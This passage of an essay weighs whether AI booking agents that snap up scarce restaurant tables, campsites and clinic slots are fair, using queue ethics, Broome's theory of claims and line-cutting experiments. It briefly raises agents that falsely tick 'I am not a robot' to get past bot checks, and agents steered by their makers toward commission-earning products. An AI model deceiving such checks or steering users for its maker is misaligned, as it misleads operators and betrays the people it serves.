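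Booking sites can ask the same question with a tick box or a puzzle. Software that ticks a box saying "I am not a robot" gives a false answer to get something its user might have been refused if it had answered truthfully. That looks like fraud in Mill's sense, even though it deceives the operator and not the other diners, just as a candidate who fools the examiner wins by fraud. Typing in a security code that the user has passed on is different, because the code checks whose account it is, and the answer is true. So an agent that looks like a person doesn't commit fraud unless it lies, or disguises itself to get past a check meant to detect software.

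### From an alarm clock to an agent

People have always competed for bookings with unequal equipment, and few people think it unfair for a household with a fibre connection to compete with one on a slow line. Defenders say that an agent is one more piece of equipment. The table compares it with six other kinds of help, using an example in which 400 people compete for 20 restaurant tables and someone booking by hand has a 5% chance.

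| Help | Advantage at the release | Who can get it | Must the user be there? | Load on the booking system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm clock | From no chance to 5%, for someone who would have forgotten | Almost anyone | Yes | One ordinary visitor |
| Fast broadband | A fraction of a second | People who can afford it and live where companies offer it | Yes | One ordinary visitor |
| Autofill | A few seconds of typing | Almost anyone with a browser | Yes | One ordinary visitor |
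| Helpful friend | A second try, for a chance of almost 10% | People with willing friends | No | One extra visitor |
| Paid line-stander | Whatever place the hired person can get | People who can pay for someone's time | Only at the end, if at all | One person in line, or one extra visitor online |
| Script | Up to 100%, if few rivals have one | Programmers, and people who find a ready-made one | No | From a check every few minutes to 100 a second |
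| AI agent | Up to 100%, if it works and few rivals have one | Anyone with access to a suitable assistant | No | For Instinct, about 200 requests an hour, and one check every 0.4 seconds at releases |

Having many friends try for the same booking can help a good deal. *New Reservation Systems Have Complicated Camping* (Williams, 2023) describes Alina Morse and friends and family in 14 other households refreshing a reservation page just before 7 a.m., hoping for campsites at Fort Flagler, a state park in Washington. None of them got one. At the restaurant, 15 people trying on behalf of one party would have a 53% chance of getting at least one table. An agent that comes first only half the time gives its user about the same chance.

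Other programmers besides Hung have gained this kind of advantage from scripts. The Billfold's *When It’s You Against the Bot Makers, You Lose* (2013) describes how Diogo Monica, a San Francisco programmer, wrote a bot to book tables at State Bird Provisions because other people's bots were taking them. "You fight fire with fire," he said. His bot sometimes got him two or three reservations in a day, and he thought he had eaten there about 15 times. Adventure Journal's *How Technology Decides Whether You Get the Campsite You Want* (2019) reports that people were posting free campsite scripts online for anyone who could program in Python, and that one Reddit user had given his a simple interface for everyone else. The Week's *It's not your imagination* quotes The New Yorker on restaurant bots that might check for tables ten or even a hundred times a second.

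A fast agent is like a fast broadband connection in that neither overtakes a request that has already arrived or takes a table from someone who has booked it. Broadband also costs money and isn't available everywhere, so unequal access alone can't make a tool unfair.

The comparison with a faster internet connection is much weaker on the size of the advantage. A slightly faster connection matters only when two people click at almost the same moment, whereas an agent takes over the reading and clicking, which are the slow part. The person with broadband also has to be at the screen, and she can hardly try for more than one restaurant at noon. Her neighbour's agent can try ten while he is at work. Her fast connection also puts no extra load on the site.

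Defenders sometimes ask critics where fair help stops. An alarm clock is fine, broadband helps a little more, autofill adds a little to that, and a script that also presses the button saves just one more click. They conclude that if no single step makes the help unfair, the agent must be fair too.

This argument can be reversed to reach the opposite conclusion. Someone could start with a bot that checks 100 times a second under false names, remove one small advantage at a time, and conclude that alarm clocks are unfair. The flaw is that small differences can add up to a large one. Driving one kilometre an hour faster doesn't make a safe speed dangerous, but driving 60 faster can.

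The steps from booking by hand to using an agent are not all small. Up to autofill, the user has to be present, and her attention limits how often she can try. That limit disappears when software presses the button. Campnab, which alerts campers when a site comes free, draws its line near this point. In *Auto-booking campsites is a bad idea*, the company says that having an app make the booking is "typically a no-no" and that others who tried it had to stop. The line suits a company that sells alerts, but it shows that people can draw one and work with it. Some cases will still be borderline, such as a browser extension that presses the button while the user watches. It would be harsh to blame someone for guessing wrong about those before the operator has said anything.

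Defenders of booking agents make a better challenge when they ask critics for a reason to object to agents, rather than for a line between agents and acceptable tools. Everything that critics dislike about agents is also true of something they accept. A person whose friend books for her isn't present for the booking either, and a practised person booking by hand may get a table at every release. But an agent can combine all of these features and take some of them much further. If that is the reason to object, slower agents should be easier to defend. An agent that looks for a table about once an hour and fills in the form at a person's pace is very much like a friend doing a favour. The comparison with ordinary tools is a good defence of that agent, but a much weaker defence of one that checks 150 times a minute.

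### Paying someone to wait

Perplexity itself, according to aicentral, compares older software to a wrench in the user's hands but says that agents are also becoming labour, like an assistant or employee. That puts an agent closer to a paid line-stander than to broadband, and philosophers and economists were arguing about paid line-standing well before AI agents could make bookings.

The best-known critic, Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel, begins *What Money Can't Buy* with a chapter on jumping the queue. He doesn't object every time someone pays for better treatment. In the PBS interview *What Money Can't Buy and What It Shouldn't Buy*, he says it is fine to buy a pass for special parking at Boston's airport. He is more troubled by companies in Washington that supply people to stand in line for others. City Journal's review of the book, also titled *What Money Can't Buy*, gives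 another of his examples, in which some people stand in line for tickets to free Shakespeare performances in New York and then sell them.

Sandel objects partly on grounds of fairness, because what people will pay for a place depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want it. Saylor Academy illustrates his view with a teenager who camps out overnight for concert tickets and a Wall Street trader who would stay at home if he couldn't buy his way in. Sandel also argues that selling some things corrupts them. In his view, a seat at a congressional hearing lets citizens observe their own government, and a free play is a gift to the city, so a market in places wrongly treats both as commodities.

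Sandel's charge of corruption has little force at most restaurants, which are businesses selling dinner. People can already buy better access to tables. Dorsia, a membership service, charges between $200 and $25,000 a year for access to sought-after tables, according to Valinsky. The Week reported in 2024 that Resy kept some tables for holders of an American Express card that cost $695 a year, and moved those cardholders up its waiting lists. Infostart reports that celebrities in London pay Kimberley Coke to get them good tables through her contacts. The corruption charge would matter more for a campsite in a public park or a cheap swimming class, which public bodies provide so that people can use them whatever their income.

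His fairness objection applies wherever the help costs money. Spot, a service that helps people get tables that are hard to book, charges $15 to $50 a month, according to ynet. That is cheap compared with Dorsia, but still too much for some people who book by hand.

One reply to Sandel is that payment makes no difference to the people behind. If a man holds a place in line for his sister, they wait as long as they would if she had paid him. Anyone who accepts the favour but objects to the fee therefore needs another reason. Sandel can answer that a fee lets people with money do this every time, while favours are limited by how many friends a person has. But if that is the problem, a free booking agent available to everyone would largely solve it.

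In *Commodifying the Queue*, Peacock (2023) finds Sandel's account of the corruption in queues for congressional hearings unsatisfactory. He offers another account, on which society could overcome the corruption by remedying background inequality. A reader who accepts this for hearings has reason to worry less about booking agents themselves and more about who has them.

In Project Syndicate, the economist Raghuram Rajan considers what the line for a hearing is for. If the aim is efficiency, an auction makes sense, because a lawyer contributes more by preparing briefs than by standing in line. If the aim is solidarity, executives should have to wait next to jobless teenagers, and tickets should not be transferable. If both aims matter, he suggests tolerating hired line-standers, "so long as they do not corner all of the seats".

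This is a sensible compromise for a physical line, but agents could quickly break his condition. To corner the seats at a hearing, someone has to hire a person to stand in line for each one. At the restaurant, 20 diners with reliable agents can corner the tables without hiring anyone or knowing about each other.

### Help for people who cannot be there

First come, first served has never been equally convenient for everyone. Howdle (2022), in *Queuing for the Queen and the Moral Limits of Markets*, discusses the ten-mile line to see Queen Elizabeth II lying in state, which more than 250,000 people joined, some for 24 hours. He thinks a free line open to all expresses equality, since everyone has 24 hours in a day, but he admits it favours people with time to spare. A devoted royalist with an inflexible job was less likely to get in than a tourist who fancied the experience.

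A release at noon takes less of people's time, but they have to be free at that moment. A bus driver on shift can't take part, and neither can someone feeding a disabled parent. A person who controls a computer by voice can be ready on time and still lose to people using a mouse. An agent would let all three compete.

Rich people have long had others do their booking. Educated Guesswork points out that executives routinely have personal assistants and most people can't afford one, so getting similar help for $100 a month would improve many lives. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, Megan Roszak, a business founder in San Francisco, said that having an agent book an appointment with her electric company saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes.

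Defenders can add that companies make money from tedium. Groundwork Collaborative's *Taking on the Annoyance Economy* (2026), a report by Chad Maisel and the Stanford economist Neale Mahoney, estimates that everyday hassles cost Americans at least $165 billion a year in wasted time and lost money. Maisel and Mahoney argue that much of this is deliberate. They cite a study in which making subscriptions harder to cancel raised revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the product. They also cite a 2019 survey in which one in four people had put off or gone without health care because of an administrative task such as scheduling an appointment.

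Some companies rely on customers giving up while on hold, and this works less well against an agent because it doesn't get bored. Mahoney told CBS News that agents are "like a superpower for consumers" and that this gives companies a reason to block them. Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase all bar agents from making transactions for customers. On this view, a ban may protect a company's profits more than it protects other customers, so people should hesitate to treat every ban as a rule of fairness.

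Agents won't necessarily keep serving consumers' interests. Lindsay Owens, who runs Groundwork, told CBS News that their makers could steer users towards products that earn them a commission, and her organisation reports that AI is already strengthening companies' time-wasting tactics. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, think that agents will serve their users only under certain conditions, including broad public access to computing power and to capable models that the big platforms don't own. Access also matters for fairness between users. If agents go mostly to investors, the bus driver still has no chance of a table, and the office worker who used to have a 5% chance may lose it.

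The more basic objection is that when an agent takes the last table at a restaurant, the loss falls on another diner, who may be a working mother as well. The restaurant would have filled the table anyway. Cancelling a forgotten subscription is different because the loss falls on the company, which was making money from the customer's inattention. The argument about tedium is therefore strongest where there are enough places and the only obstacle is the effort of booking one, as with Roszak's electric company, and much weaker where every booking displaces someone.

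The need for access also doesn't obviously justify making an agent faster than everyone else. The bus driver complains that she has no chance while other people have 5%, and an agent that asked for a table at roughly a person's pace would remove that disadvantage. The person who uses voice control needs software that is quicker than she is, but not quicker than all her rivals. A defender can fairly say that a slow agent is useless if fast ones take every table. That is a reason for not wanting to be the only one who holds back, and it applies just as much to people who could easily have been at the screen.

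Cancellations are harder. Someone who can't look at her phone can't use an alert, so she needs software that watches for a cancelled table and books it. This necessarily gives her some advantage over people who check only now and then, but the advantage is smaller if the software checks less often. An agent that checks every ten minutes finds a cancelled table after five minutes on average, compared with nine seconds at Instinct's ordinary rate. People who book by hand and receive an alert would then often get the table first.

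Some booking tools avoid constant checking. City AM's *Google comes for Opentable with AI that books your dinner* describes a UK search feature that takes a description of the meal someone wants and returns tables they can book through partners such as TheFork and SevenRooms. The feature removes much of the tedium, but the user still has to be there to choose.

Fast agents could make access worse if restaurants respond by taking fewer bookings online. Strauss answers the phone at Bouchon Racine himself from 11 every morning, and he told The Guardian he would get rid of online booking if he could. Jeremy King, who owns Simpson's in the Strand, says people will find it easier to get a table at his restaurants by phone. A bus driver on shift at 11 can't phone Bouchon Racine then either.

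## Whether a timed release is a queue, a race or a rough lottery

People judge the agent differently depending on how they picture the noon release. Those who accuse its user of queue-jumping see the 400 people at noon as a line, while those who compare the agent to a faster connection see them as competitors. Someone who has tried six times and failed may see the release as a lottery.

### Three readings of the same minute

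If a timed release is a queue, the first request to arrive should get the first table. A user whose agent gets a request in ahead of the others has only arrived early. So viewing the release as a queue helps critics of these agents only where people already hold places before booking opens.

Huang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Born to wait?*, distinguish a timed release from two other things people call queues. At an airport, staff check passengers in continuously, so people who arrive earlier finish earlier. On a waiting list for public housing or an organ transplant, people put their names down instead of standing in line. When a booking system opens at a fixed time, turning up early doesn't get anyone a place sooner. Huang and colleagues still call this a queue because they expect people who put more time and energy into waiting to have a better chance of a place.

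If a release is a race, people are supposed to try to get there first, and the dispute is about which means are fair. The United States gave away land by race in Oklahoma in the late nineteenth century, when thousands of settlers set off at a signal to claim plots. Settlers could ride fast horses, but the law barred "sooners", who slipped in before the signal, from claiming land. An agent that sends its first request when bookings open at noon is more like a settler on a fast horse than a sooner.

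Taking a taxi in a foot race is cheating because the race is meant to test the runners. A booking release doesn't test anything the restaurant cares about, so it is hard to see why booking by hand should be the proper way to get a table. Anyone who wants to limit the tools people use has to point to something the operator has said, or to what everyone taking part could reasonably expect.

*Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* examines more than 73,000 homestead claims from five land rushes and one land lottery. People raced faster for better land, and also when racing was easier. Booking agents make it very easy to race for a table, which helps to explain why someone would check for a reservation 150 times a minute.

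Perry and Zarsky, in *Queues in Law*, treat *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 dispute over a fox in New York, as a variation on first-come-first-served. Post was hunting the fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Pierson won because a person comes to own a wild animal by taking it, not by chasing it. Someone who has had the booking page open since 11.30 and loses the table to an agent is in Post's position. But the court decided only who owned the fox, so one can accept its decision and still think Pierson behaved badly.

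On the lottery reading, a timed release is roughly a random draw. When hundreds of people click within a second or two of each other, reaction times and network delays decide who gets a table, and nobody deserves a table for having a shorter network delay. Using an agent is then like holding extra tickets. In a raffle with 20 prizes and 399 tickets in other people's hands, someone would need about 63 tickets to have a 95% chance of winning something. A reliable agent with no rival agents has a better chance than that of getting a table.

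The lottery reading is the least favourable to the agent's user, because a lottery is fair only if the chances are fair. It is also the easiest to doubt, since nobody draws lots and a practised person booking by hand always had, in effect, more than one ticket. But going from one ticket to 63 is a much bigger change than going from one to two or three. It seems reasonable to say that a release was a poor lottery when everyone booked by hand, and that it stops being a lottery when a few good agents take part.

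### Scarcity and bottlenecks

*Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks* (2024) favours lotteries under scarcity, where some people never get the good, and queues at bottlenecks, where everyone gets it in time and the only issue is who goes first. Dishaw makes a similar distinction in *Fair Queuing*, a teaching module for a Harvard computer science course. For goods that run out, such as intensive care beds, the main problem is giving people fair access, while for goods that don't, such as a server's capacity or boarding a plane, the problem is sharing the burden of waiting.

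Queues suit bottlenecks because they make waits more equal, as in John and Millum's kidney example. Suppose 400 people are waiting at a clinic that sees 20 a day, and 20 more join each day. If the clinic sees people in order of arrival, everyone waits 20 days. If it draws 20 names at random each morning, the average wait is still 20 days, but about one patient in 22 is still waiting after 60 days.

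The 380 people who miss out at the restaurant don't move up a line, so serving people in order only decides which 20 will eat. A draw could do that without favouring faster people.

A timed release can also be a bottleneck. Denmark's tax authority publishes the assessments of 4.5 million residents online on an announced date. Many people log on at once, but everyone gets to see their own assessment, so software that got in first would only delay other people a little.

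A popular restaurant could also count as a bottleneck, since people who miss one Friday can try for another, but that depends on how often it releases tables. Someone with a 5% chance each time has about a 95% chance of getting at least one table in 60 tries, which takes two months if the restaurant releases a day's tables every morning. If it releases a month's tables at a time, 12 tries take a year, and about 54% of people would still have no table by then. The restaurant also doesn't keep track of who has already missed out, as it would if it ran a real queue. And a later table doesn't help someone who needs a particular date, such as a birthday.

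Cancelled tables can be reallocated through a queue or a race. A numbered waiting list is a queue, even though most people on it may never get a table for that Friday. An agent can still help its user join early. Tokarski (2024), in *Pricing priorities in waitlists*, points out that when joining is free, everyone with any use for the good has a reason to sign up, so some of it goes to people with little need for it. An alert sent to everyone at once starts a small race, which becomes more like a lottery as more people respond.

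A backlog of appointments is the clearest bottleneck. Fairness there usually means that earlier requests get earlier service, a view that appears in *Regulating Wait-Driven Requests in Queues* (Freund, Hausman and Weng, 2025), which deals with asylum backlogs. Suppose the clinic means to see its 400 patients in order, but an agent gets the last of them into tomorrow's first appointment. She gains 19 days. Everyone else moves back one place, which pushes the last patient on each of the first 19 days to the next day. Nobody loses an appointment, but those 19 patients each wait a day longer, which adds up to the 19 days she gains. Tokarski makes the same point about waiting lists in general, that giving one person a good sooner means others get it later.

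So the agent is most clearly jumping a queue at the clinic, where it delays each of the other patients very little on average, though one of those 19 may be getting worse by the day. At the restaurant it is much harder to say that anyone has jumped a queue, but somebody loses a whole dinner. An agent can also fill a clinic appointment without harming anyone, if a patient cancels so late that the slot would otherwise have stayed empty. The agent's user then comes off the waiting list, and the people behind her move up.

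People at a bottleneck can also be served fairly in an order other than arrival. Dishaw gave students the example of a call centre with one 30-minute call at the head of the line and nine five-minute calls behind it. Moving the long call to the back cuts the total waiting time from 450 minutes to 225, but makes that caller wait 45 minutes. The students compared how much longer each caller would wait because of the change, so they always favoured the short calls. Dishaw points out that comparing everyone's total wait instead would protect whoever has already waited longest. A clinic could defend either policy, but it would be hard to defend putting the callers with the best software first.

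### Whether diners have claims

The philosopher John Broome explains why a lottery can be the fair way to hand out something scarce. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) describes his theory that fairness requires satisfying people's claims to a good in proportion to their strength. For Broome, a claim is a reason to give someone the good because it is owed to her, not merely because she wants it or would enjoy it.

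People can get shares of a divisible good in proportion to their claims. When a single good can't be divided, Broome thinks a weighted lottery is the best substitute, because it gives everyone a chance in place of a share. If one patient's claim to the last bed is twice as strong as another's, the first should have a two-thirds chance and the second one-third.

Broome's theory is about how people do compared with each other. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him saying that if everyone has an equal claim and gets the same amount, fairness is perfect even if they get "none at all". By that standard, a restaurant that left all 20 tables empty would be perfectly fair to the 400 people. Broome thinks other things matter besides fairness, and those are the reason to fill the tables, so the result is less absurd than it sounds.

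If the 400 people have equal claims, they should have equal chances. One reliable agent makes its user's chance 21 times as high as anyone else's. On Broome's theory this would be fair only if the user's claim were also 21 times as strong, and sending a text doesn't make it that strong.

But it is doubtful that would-be diners have claims in this sense because, as defenders of agents point out, an ordinary restaurant doesn't owe anyone a table. On Broome's theory, chances should be in proportion to claims. If nobody has a claim, the theory gives no reason to call the result unfair, whether the tables go to the fastest, the luckiest or the chef's relatives.

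The restaurant might create claims by announcing that it will serve people in order, since John and Millum think such an announcement commits the restaurant to people who rely on it. But then it owes them a response to their requests in turn. It owes the agent's user the same, so giving him the table keeps its word to everyone. *Quantifying Fairness in Queuing Systems* (2008) separates the fairness of a queue from fairness more broadly, and a restaurant could follow the order perfectly and still leave tables to whoever can afford the best agent.

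Public operators are in a different position. Residents plausibly have equal claims to a campsite in a state park, because the park exists for all of them. Sicker patients have stronger claims to treatment. A child who can't swim may have a better claim to a beginners' class than one who can swim a little. A first-come-first-served release gives people chances according to their speed and free time rather than their claims, and agents make the mismatch much worse.

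Even here, Broome's theory supports a complaint against the park more directly than one against the camper with an agent. The park hands out the campsites, so it owes people fair chances, and it has chosen a procedure that doesn't give them. To show that the camper wrongs the others, a critic needs a further principle, such as that people shouldn't knowingly exploit a procedure that treats others unfairly. That principle is plausible, but under it some people who book by hand would also be in the wrong, including Alina Morse's 14 helpful households.

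### Waiting as a sign of desire

Economists have reason to like a line because it can work like a price. The usual starting point is Barzel's *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (1974). Tokarski credits Barzel and others with the observation that when waiting is about equally burdensome for everyone, the people who want the good most will wait longest for it. Lecture notes from Clemson University (2005) describe a similar model for waiting lists, in which fewer people join as the expected wait gets longer, just as fewer people buy something as its price rises. So a restaurant that doesn't want to sell its reservations might still get them to the keenest diners by making people wait.

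Suppose one table is left, and it goes to whoever will wait longest. The most hours a person will wait is the table's value to them divided by the value of an hour of their time.

| Diner | Value of the table | Value of an hour | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120 | $20 | 6 hours |
| B | $80 | $20 | 4 hours |
| C | $40 | $20 | 2 hours |
| D | $30 | $20 | 1.5 hours |

If all four wait in person, A, who wants the table most, gets it. If D instead has an agent that waits without taking any of D's time or effort, D can outlast everybody, and the table goes to the person who wants it least. The length of D's wait no longer shows how much D wants the table, because D would have sent the agent even for a table worth $1.

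If all four have agents, waiting reveals nothing about any of them, and the table goes to one of them more or less at random. Tokarski distinguishes queues, in which people use up their time, from waiting lists, in which the only drawback of waiting is getting the good later. Agents turn the queue into a waiting list, and people who barely want a table join in because trying takes no time or effort.

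A random result among agents may not be a loss. To win by waiting in person, A has to outlast B, which takes about four hours of A's time, worth $80. The table is worth $120 to A, so A gains only $40, and anyone who waited and lost has wasted their time. With four agents and a random result, the table is worth $67.50 on average to whoever gets it, and nobody waits. The comparison would change if A wanted the table much more than the others did, because the value lost when A missed out would then exceed the value of the time saved.

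The waiting also never measured desire alone, because a place in line also depends on how much time people can spare. Suppose A is a surgeon whose time is worth $60 an hour. A will now wait only two hours, so B gets the table despite wanting it less. Waiting doesn't necessarily favour the poor either, even if they have more time to offer than money. Alderman (1987) found this in *Allocation of goods through non-price mechanisms*, a study of goods that people got by waiting. Price, as Sandel complains, mixes desire with wealth. *The Efficient Queue and the Case Against Dynamic Pricing* compares price and place in line as indicators of desire and argues that the case for rationing by price is weak.

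Huang and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory with 344 students. In their main comparison, groups of five competed for three appointment slots, or groups of seven for two. The researchers told each student privately what a slot would be worth to them. Until the slots opened, students could earn money by counting dots on a screen, but not while holding a place in the queue. Other groups entered a lottery, which took a few seconds.

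Students in the queue groups spent almost two-thirds of the four minutes before the release waiting in line. Those for whom a slot was worth most, relative to what they could earn by counting dots, were no more likely to get one. Most students didn't adjust their waiting to what the slot was worth. In the groups of seven, 77% of the waits lasted less than five seconds or more than 235 of the 240 seconds. Including lost earnings, the queue cost those groups about six times as much as the lottery and allocated the slots no better.

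This is fairly strong evidence that a line can be a bad measure of how much people want something, though not that it always is. The most valuable slot in the experiment was worth only 50% more than the least valuable, while one person may badly want a particular dinner and another may hardly care. The experiment also counted places from the moment a student joined, so it is closer to an online waiting room than to a scramble at noon. In a scramble, who gets a table probably reveals even less about who wants it most, because waiting for an hour beforehand helps no more than logging in a minute early. A booking agent therefore has little of that information to destroy. It does more damage where people have to watch for cancellations for days, since someone who keeps looking all week probably does want the table.

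### Finding out which it is

The phrase "first come, first served" doesn't settle whether a timed release is a queue, a race or a lottery. Perry and Zarsky examine the rule's fairness, which they divide into equality and desert, and its efficiency. A lottery would serve equality as well as a queue does, or better where the good is scarce. Desert fits a race, or a queue where people earn their place by waiting patiently. Efficiency might favour any of the three, depending on whether the operator wants the keenest customers or just wants the tables booked quickly.

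Their legal examples are as mixed as the values. An American statute of 1860 required telegraph companies to send messages in the order received, but put government dispatches first. BP's compensation fund for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill handled claims in order, but let people in financial need go to the front. Perry and Zarsky conclude that no single set of justifications fits every use of the rule, so one has to ask what it is for in each case.

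The best evidence of whether a release is meant as a queue, a race or a lottery is what the operator said beforehand. A parks agency that says it wants every resident to have the same chance is describing a lottery, even if its software gives campsites to whoever books fastest. A camper who reads that and sends a fast agent knows he is working against the agency's aim. A restaurant that says only that its tables open at noon hasn't told anyone which it intends. An explanation the restaurant gives after an agent has won a table is weaker evidence, because the people booking at noon couldn't have known about it.

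How the booking system treats people who come early also helps show which kind of release it is. The system is running a queue if it puts them in a waiting room in order of arrival, and a lottery if it shuffles everyone who is there at noon, in which case arriving early with an agent gains nothing. If people who miss out keep their places for next time, the operator is treating the shortage as a bottleneck. A limit of one table per person is less helpful, since it would make sense in a queue, a race or a lottery.

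An operator also shows what it wants by how it treats winners. State Bird Provisions cancelled the reservations of a programmer who kept getting in, which suggests that it didn't see its tables as prizes for the fastest. Resy has moved holders of an expensive credit card up its waiting lists, so it can't easily claim to give everyone an equal chance. Many small restaurants probably use first-come-first-served because it came with the booking software, and have never thought about its purpose. In that case nothing the operator has said or done indicates whether the release is a queue, a race or a lottery, and someone using an agent and someone booking by hand can reasonably disagree about which it is.

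## How people judge cutting in line and help from software

People may share an unwritten rule about how to behave at a release even when the operator hasn't said what the release is for. Physical lines depend largely on such rules. No law requires shoppers to go to the back of a checkout line, but nearly all of them do. If the same custom covers software, someone who uses a booking agent breaks it even at a restaurant with no policy on bots.

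### Who objects to an intruder

In a study published in 1986, the psychologist Stanley Milgram and his colleagues tested how people react when someone cuts in line. Their assistants cut into 129 lines at railway stations, betting shops and other places in New York. According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, each assistant stepped between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here" in a neutral tone, and faced forward. The assistants left as soon as someone told them off, or after a minute.

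In about half the lines, nobody reacted. In 10% someone tapped the intruder on the shoulder or pushed them out, in 21% someone objected aloud, and in 15% people only glared or gestured. In some trials Milgram had put one or two silent assistants in the line, directly behind the spot where the intruder would step in. *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?* (Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the share of people who objected at each position.

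| Intruders | Silent assistants behind them | Person just ahead | First real customer behind | Next real customer behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 23% | 36% | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 13% | 17% | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 22% | 87% | 44% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 15% | 12% |

Each row covers only about 20 lines, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But a second intruder had a large effect on the person directly behind, as did a silent assistant standing in between.

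An intruder delays everyone behind them equally, yet people further back hardly ever objected. When there were no silent assistants, more than one in five people just ahead of the intruder objected, although they lost nothing. France Leclerc, who ran four later studies of lines with colleagues, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Reading Between the (Long) Lines* (1992) that people in a line expect one another to protest, and that the person right behind an intruder is under a lot of pressure. Whether someone objects seems to depend more on whether others expect them to than on whether they are delayed.

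At a timed release, nobody is responsible for objecting. The diner who would have had the twentieth table gets an error message and can't tell whether an agent or a quicker person took it. So even if few people complain to agents' users, that doesn't show that they accept agents. Similarly, nobody objected to the intruder in half of the lines Milgram studied, but that doesn't show that cutting in is fine.

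Krawczyk and colleagues also mention a 1992 study that found people accept a delay much more easily when the service provider causes it than when an intruder does. Someone who gets an error at noon could blame the restaurant's website or other people's bots, and may be angrier if she suspects bots, whether or not she is right.

A study of fans of the band U2 gives critics of agents better support. In two experiments, Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008, *Queuing Among U2 Fans*) asked fans waiting in overnight lines for good spots on the concert floor how they would react to people pushing in. Jarrett (2008, *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*) reports that the fans were as upset by someone who pushed in behind them as by someone who pushed in ahead. So people can care about the order itself as well as their own place in it. But people waiting for a noon release, unlike the fans, are not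 standing in a line that everyone can see.

### Why strangers keep order

Scholars usually attribute unwritten rules to close-knit groups, whose members can punish one another later. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2017) examines why strangers who will probably never meet again still respect a line. It concludes that people tend to be strong reciprocators, who cooperate when others do and will punish someone who doesn't, even when doing so leaves them worse off. That would explain why people go to the back of the line without being told, and why they get angrier at an intruder than a minute's delay seems to deserve.

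In *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) tested whether people would give up money to punish someone who had treated others unfairly. Each of 161 Cornell University students divided $20 with an anonymous classmate, either evenly or by keeping $18, and 76% divided it evenly. Students then chose between sharing $10 equally with someone who had divided the money evenly and sharing $12 equally with someone who had kept $18. Most (74%) chose the $10, giving up a dollar to reward a fair stranger and punish an unfair one who had taken nothing from them.

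But people can only reciprocate if they know what others are doing. In a line, they can see who is waiting. At a release, a woman who chooses not to use Instinct can't tell whether anyone else is holding back, and nobody can thank her or rebuke the man who used it. *Cutting in Lines Social Norms in Queues* (2016) models how customers come to accept or reject intruders when no manager grants priority. People who book by hand never get to make that decision about an agent. So even if most of them disliked agents, they would struggle to establish a custom against using them without the operator's help.

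### Holding a place for someone else

Unlike an ordinary intruder, an agent also waits on behalf of a person who isn't there. Physical lines have customs about that too. In August 1967, about 10,000 people lined up at a stadium in Melbourne for their last chance to buy football tickets. Some took turns waiting, with one person holding up to four places. Researchers interviewed 216 people in the lines. In figures that Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce, 39% of those nearest the front belonged to a group that took turns, but only 25% said that keeping places for others was permissible. Unless they had some other kind of place-keeping in mind, at least 14% were taking part in something they hadn't called permissible.

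About 29% of all 216 people thought place-keeping was permissible. This suggests that many people would disapprove of an agent that waits for its user, though plenty of them would use one. The comparison is imperfect because a person holding four places took more than an agent that books one table, but people who took turns still did some of the waiting themselves.

People are more willing to let someone go ahead of them when that person asks. In a 1978 photocopier experiment, also described by Krawczyk and colleagues, 60% agreed to a bare request and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. Even when the only reason given was "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed. In *A Market for Time* (2003), randomly chosen customers were offered up to $10 to let a stranger cut in. Most agreed, and higher offers made them more likely to, but only a small minority took the money. The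 paper attributes this partly to a feeling that it is wrong to exploit other people's shortage of time.

An agent doesn't ask the other diners for anything, and a booking form gives it no way to. A nurse on shift might well persuade many of the other 399 people to let her have a table if she could tell them why she needs it. Their willingness would be some evidence that her need matters to people, but it wouldn't be permission, because she never asked.

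### When people accept cutting in

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read about a line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, with 25 scenarios across the three settings. In the deli, for example, one customer had dropped his soup spoon, another was diabetic and urgently needed sugar, and another just wanted a sandwich. Participants said whether it was acceptable to cut in. They also rated how much better or worse off cutting in would make that person and the people in line, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

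The share of people who approved of cutting in line varied by degrees from one scenario to the next. Under a flat rule against cutting, they would have condemned every case, and with an exception for anyone who didn't want the line's main service, they would have condemned some cases and allowed the rest. Of all the ratings, people's ratings of what would happen if everyone did the same correlated most strongly with their verdicts. That doesn't prove that they reached their verdicts by imagining those consequences, since someone who already disapproved might have imagined worse ones.

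*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a related study of 403 people that varied how long the intruder would delay the line, how badly off he would be if he couldn't cut in, and whether he had already waited. By those measures, the investor who wanted dinner at 4 Charles Prime Rib has a weak case, because he wanted what everyone else wanted, had not waited for it, and would have suffered little without it. He is much like the customer who wants a sandwich, while a patient in pain who uses an agent to get a clinic appointment is closer to the diabetic. But every scenario began with people already standing in line, so participants were judging exceptions to a rule they knew applied. With booking agents, people often disagree about whether any such rule applies.

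### If everyone felt free to do it

Some people judge an act by asking "what if everyone did that?", though the question may not prove that using an agent is wrong. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues told about 600 people a story about 20 holidaymakers fishing in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three used it, nothing bad would happen, but if more than seven did, the fish would be gone by the end of summer. One of them, John, wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

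76% of participants thought John could use the hook when the other 19 had no interest in it, but only 44% did when the others wanted it too and were holding back to protect the lake. John's hook was equally harmless in both versions. In a follow-up with 250 people, all the holidaymakers were interested in the hook but personally committed to traditional fishing. John's plan was accepted by 93% of those told that no amount of use would harm the fish, compared with 51% of those told that widespread use would destroy them.

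Levine and colleagues express the idea in a formula for the probability that a person will call an act acceptable:

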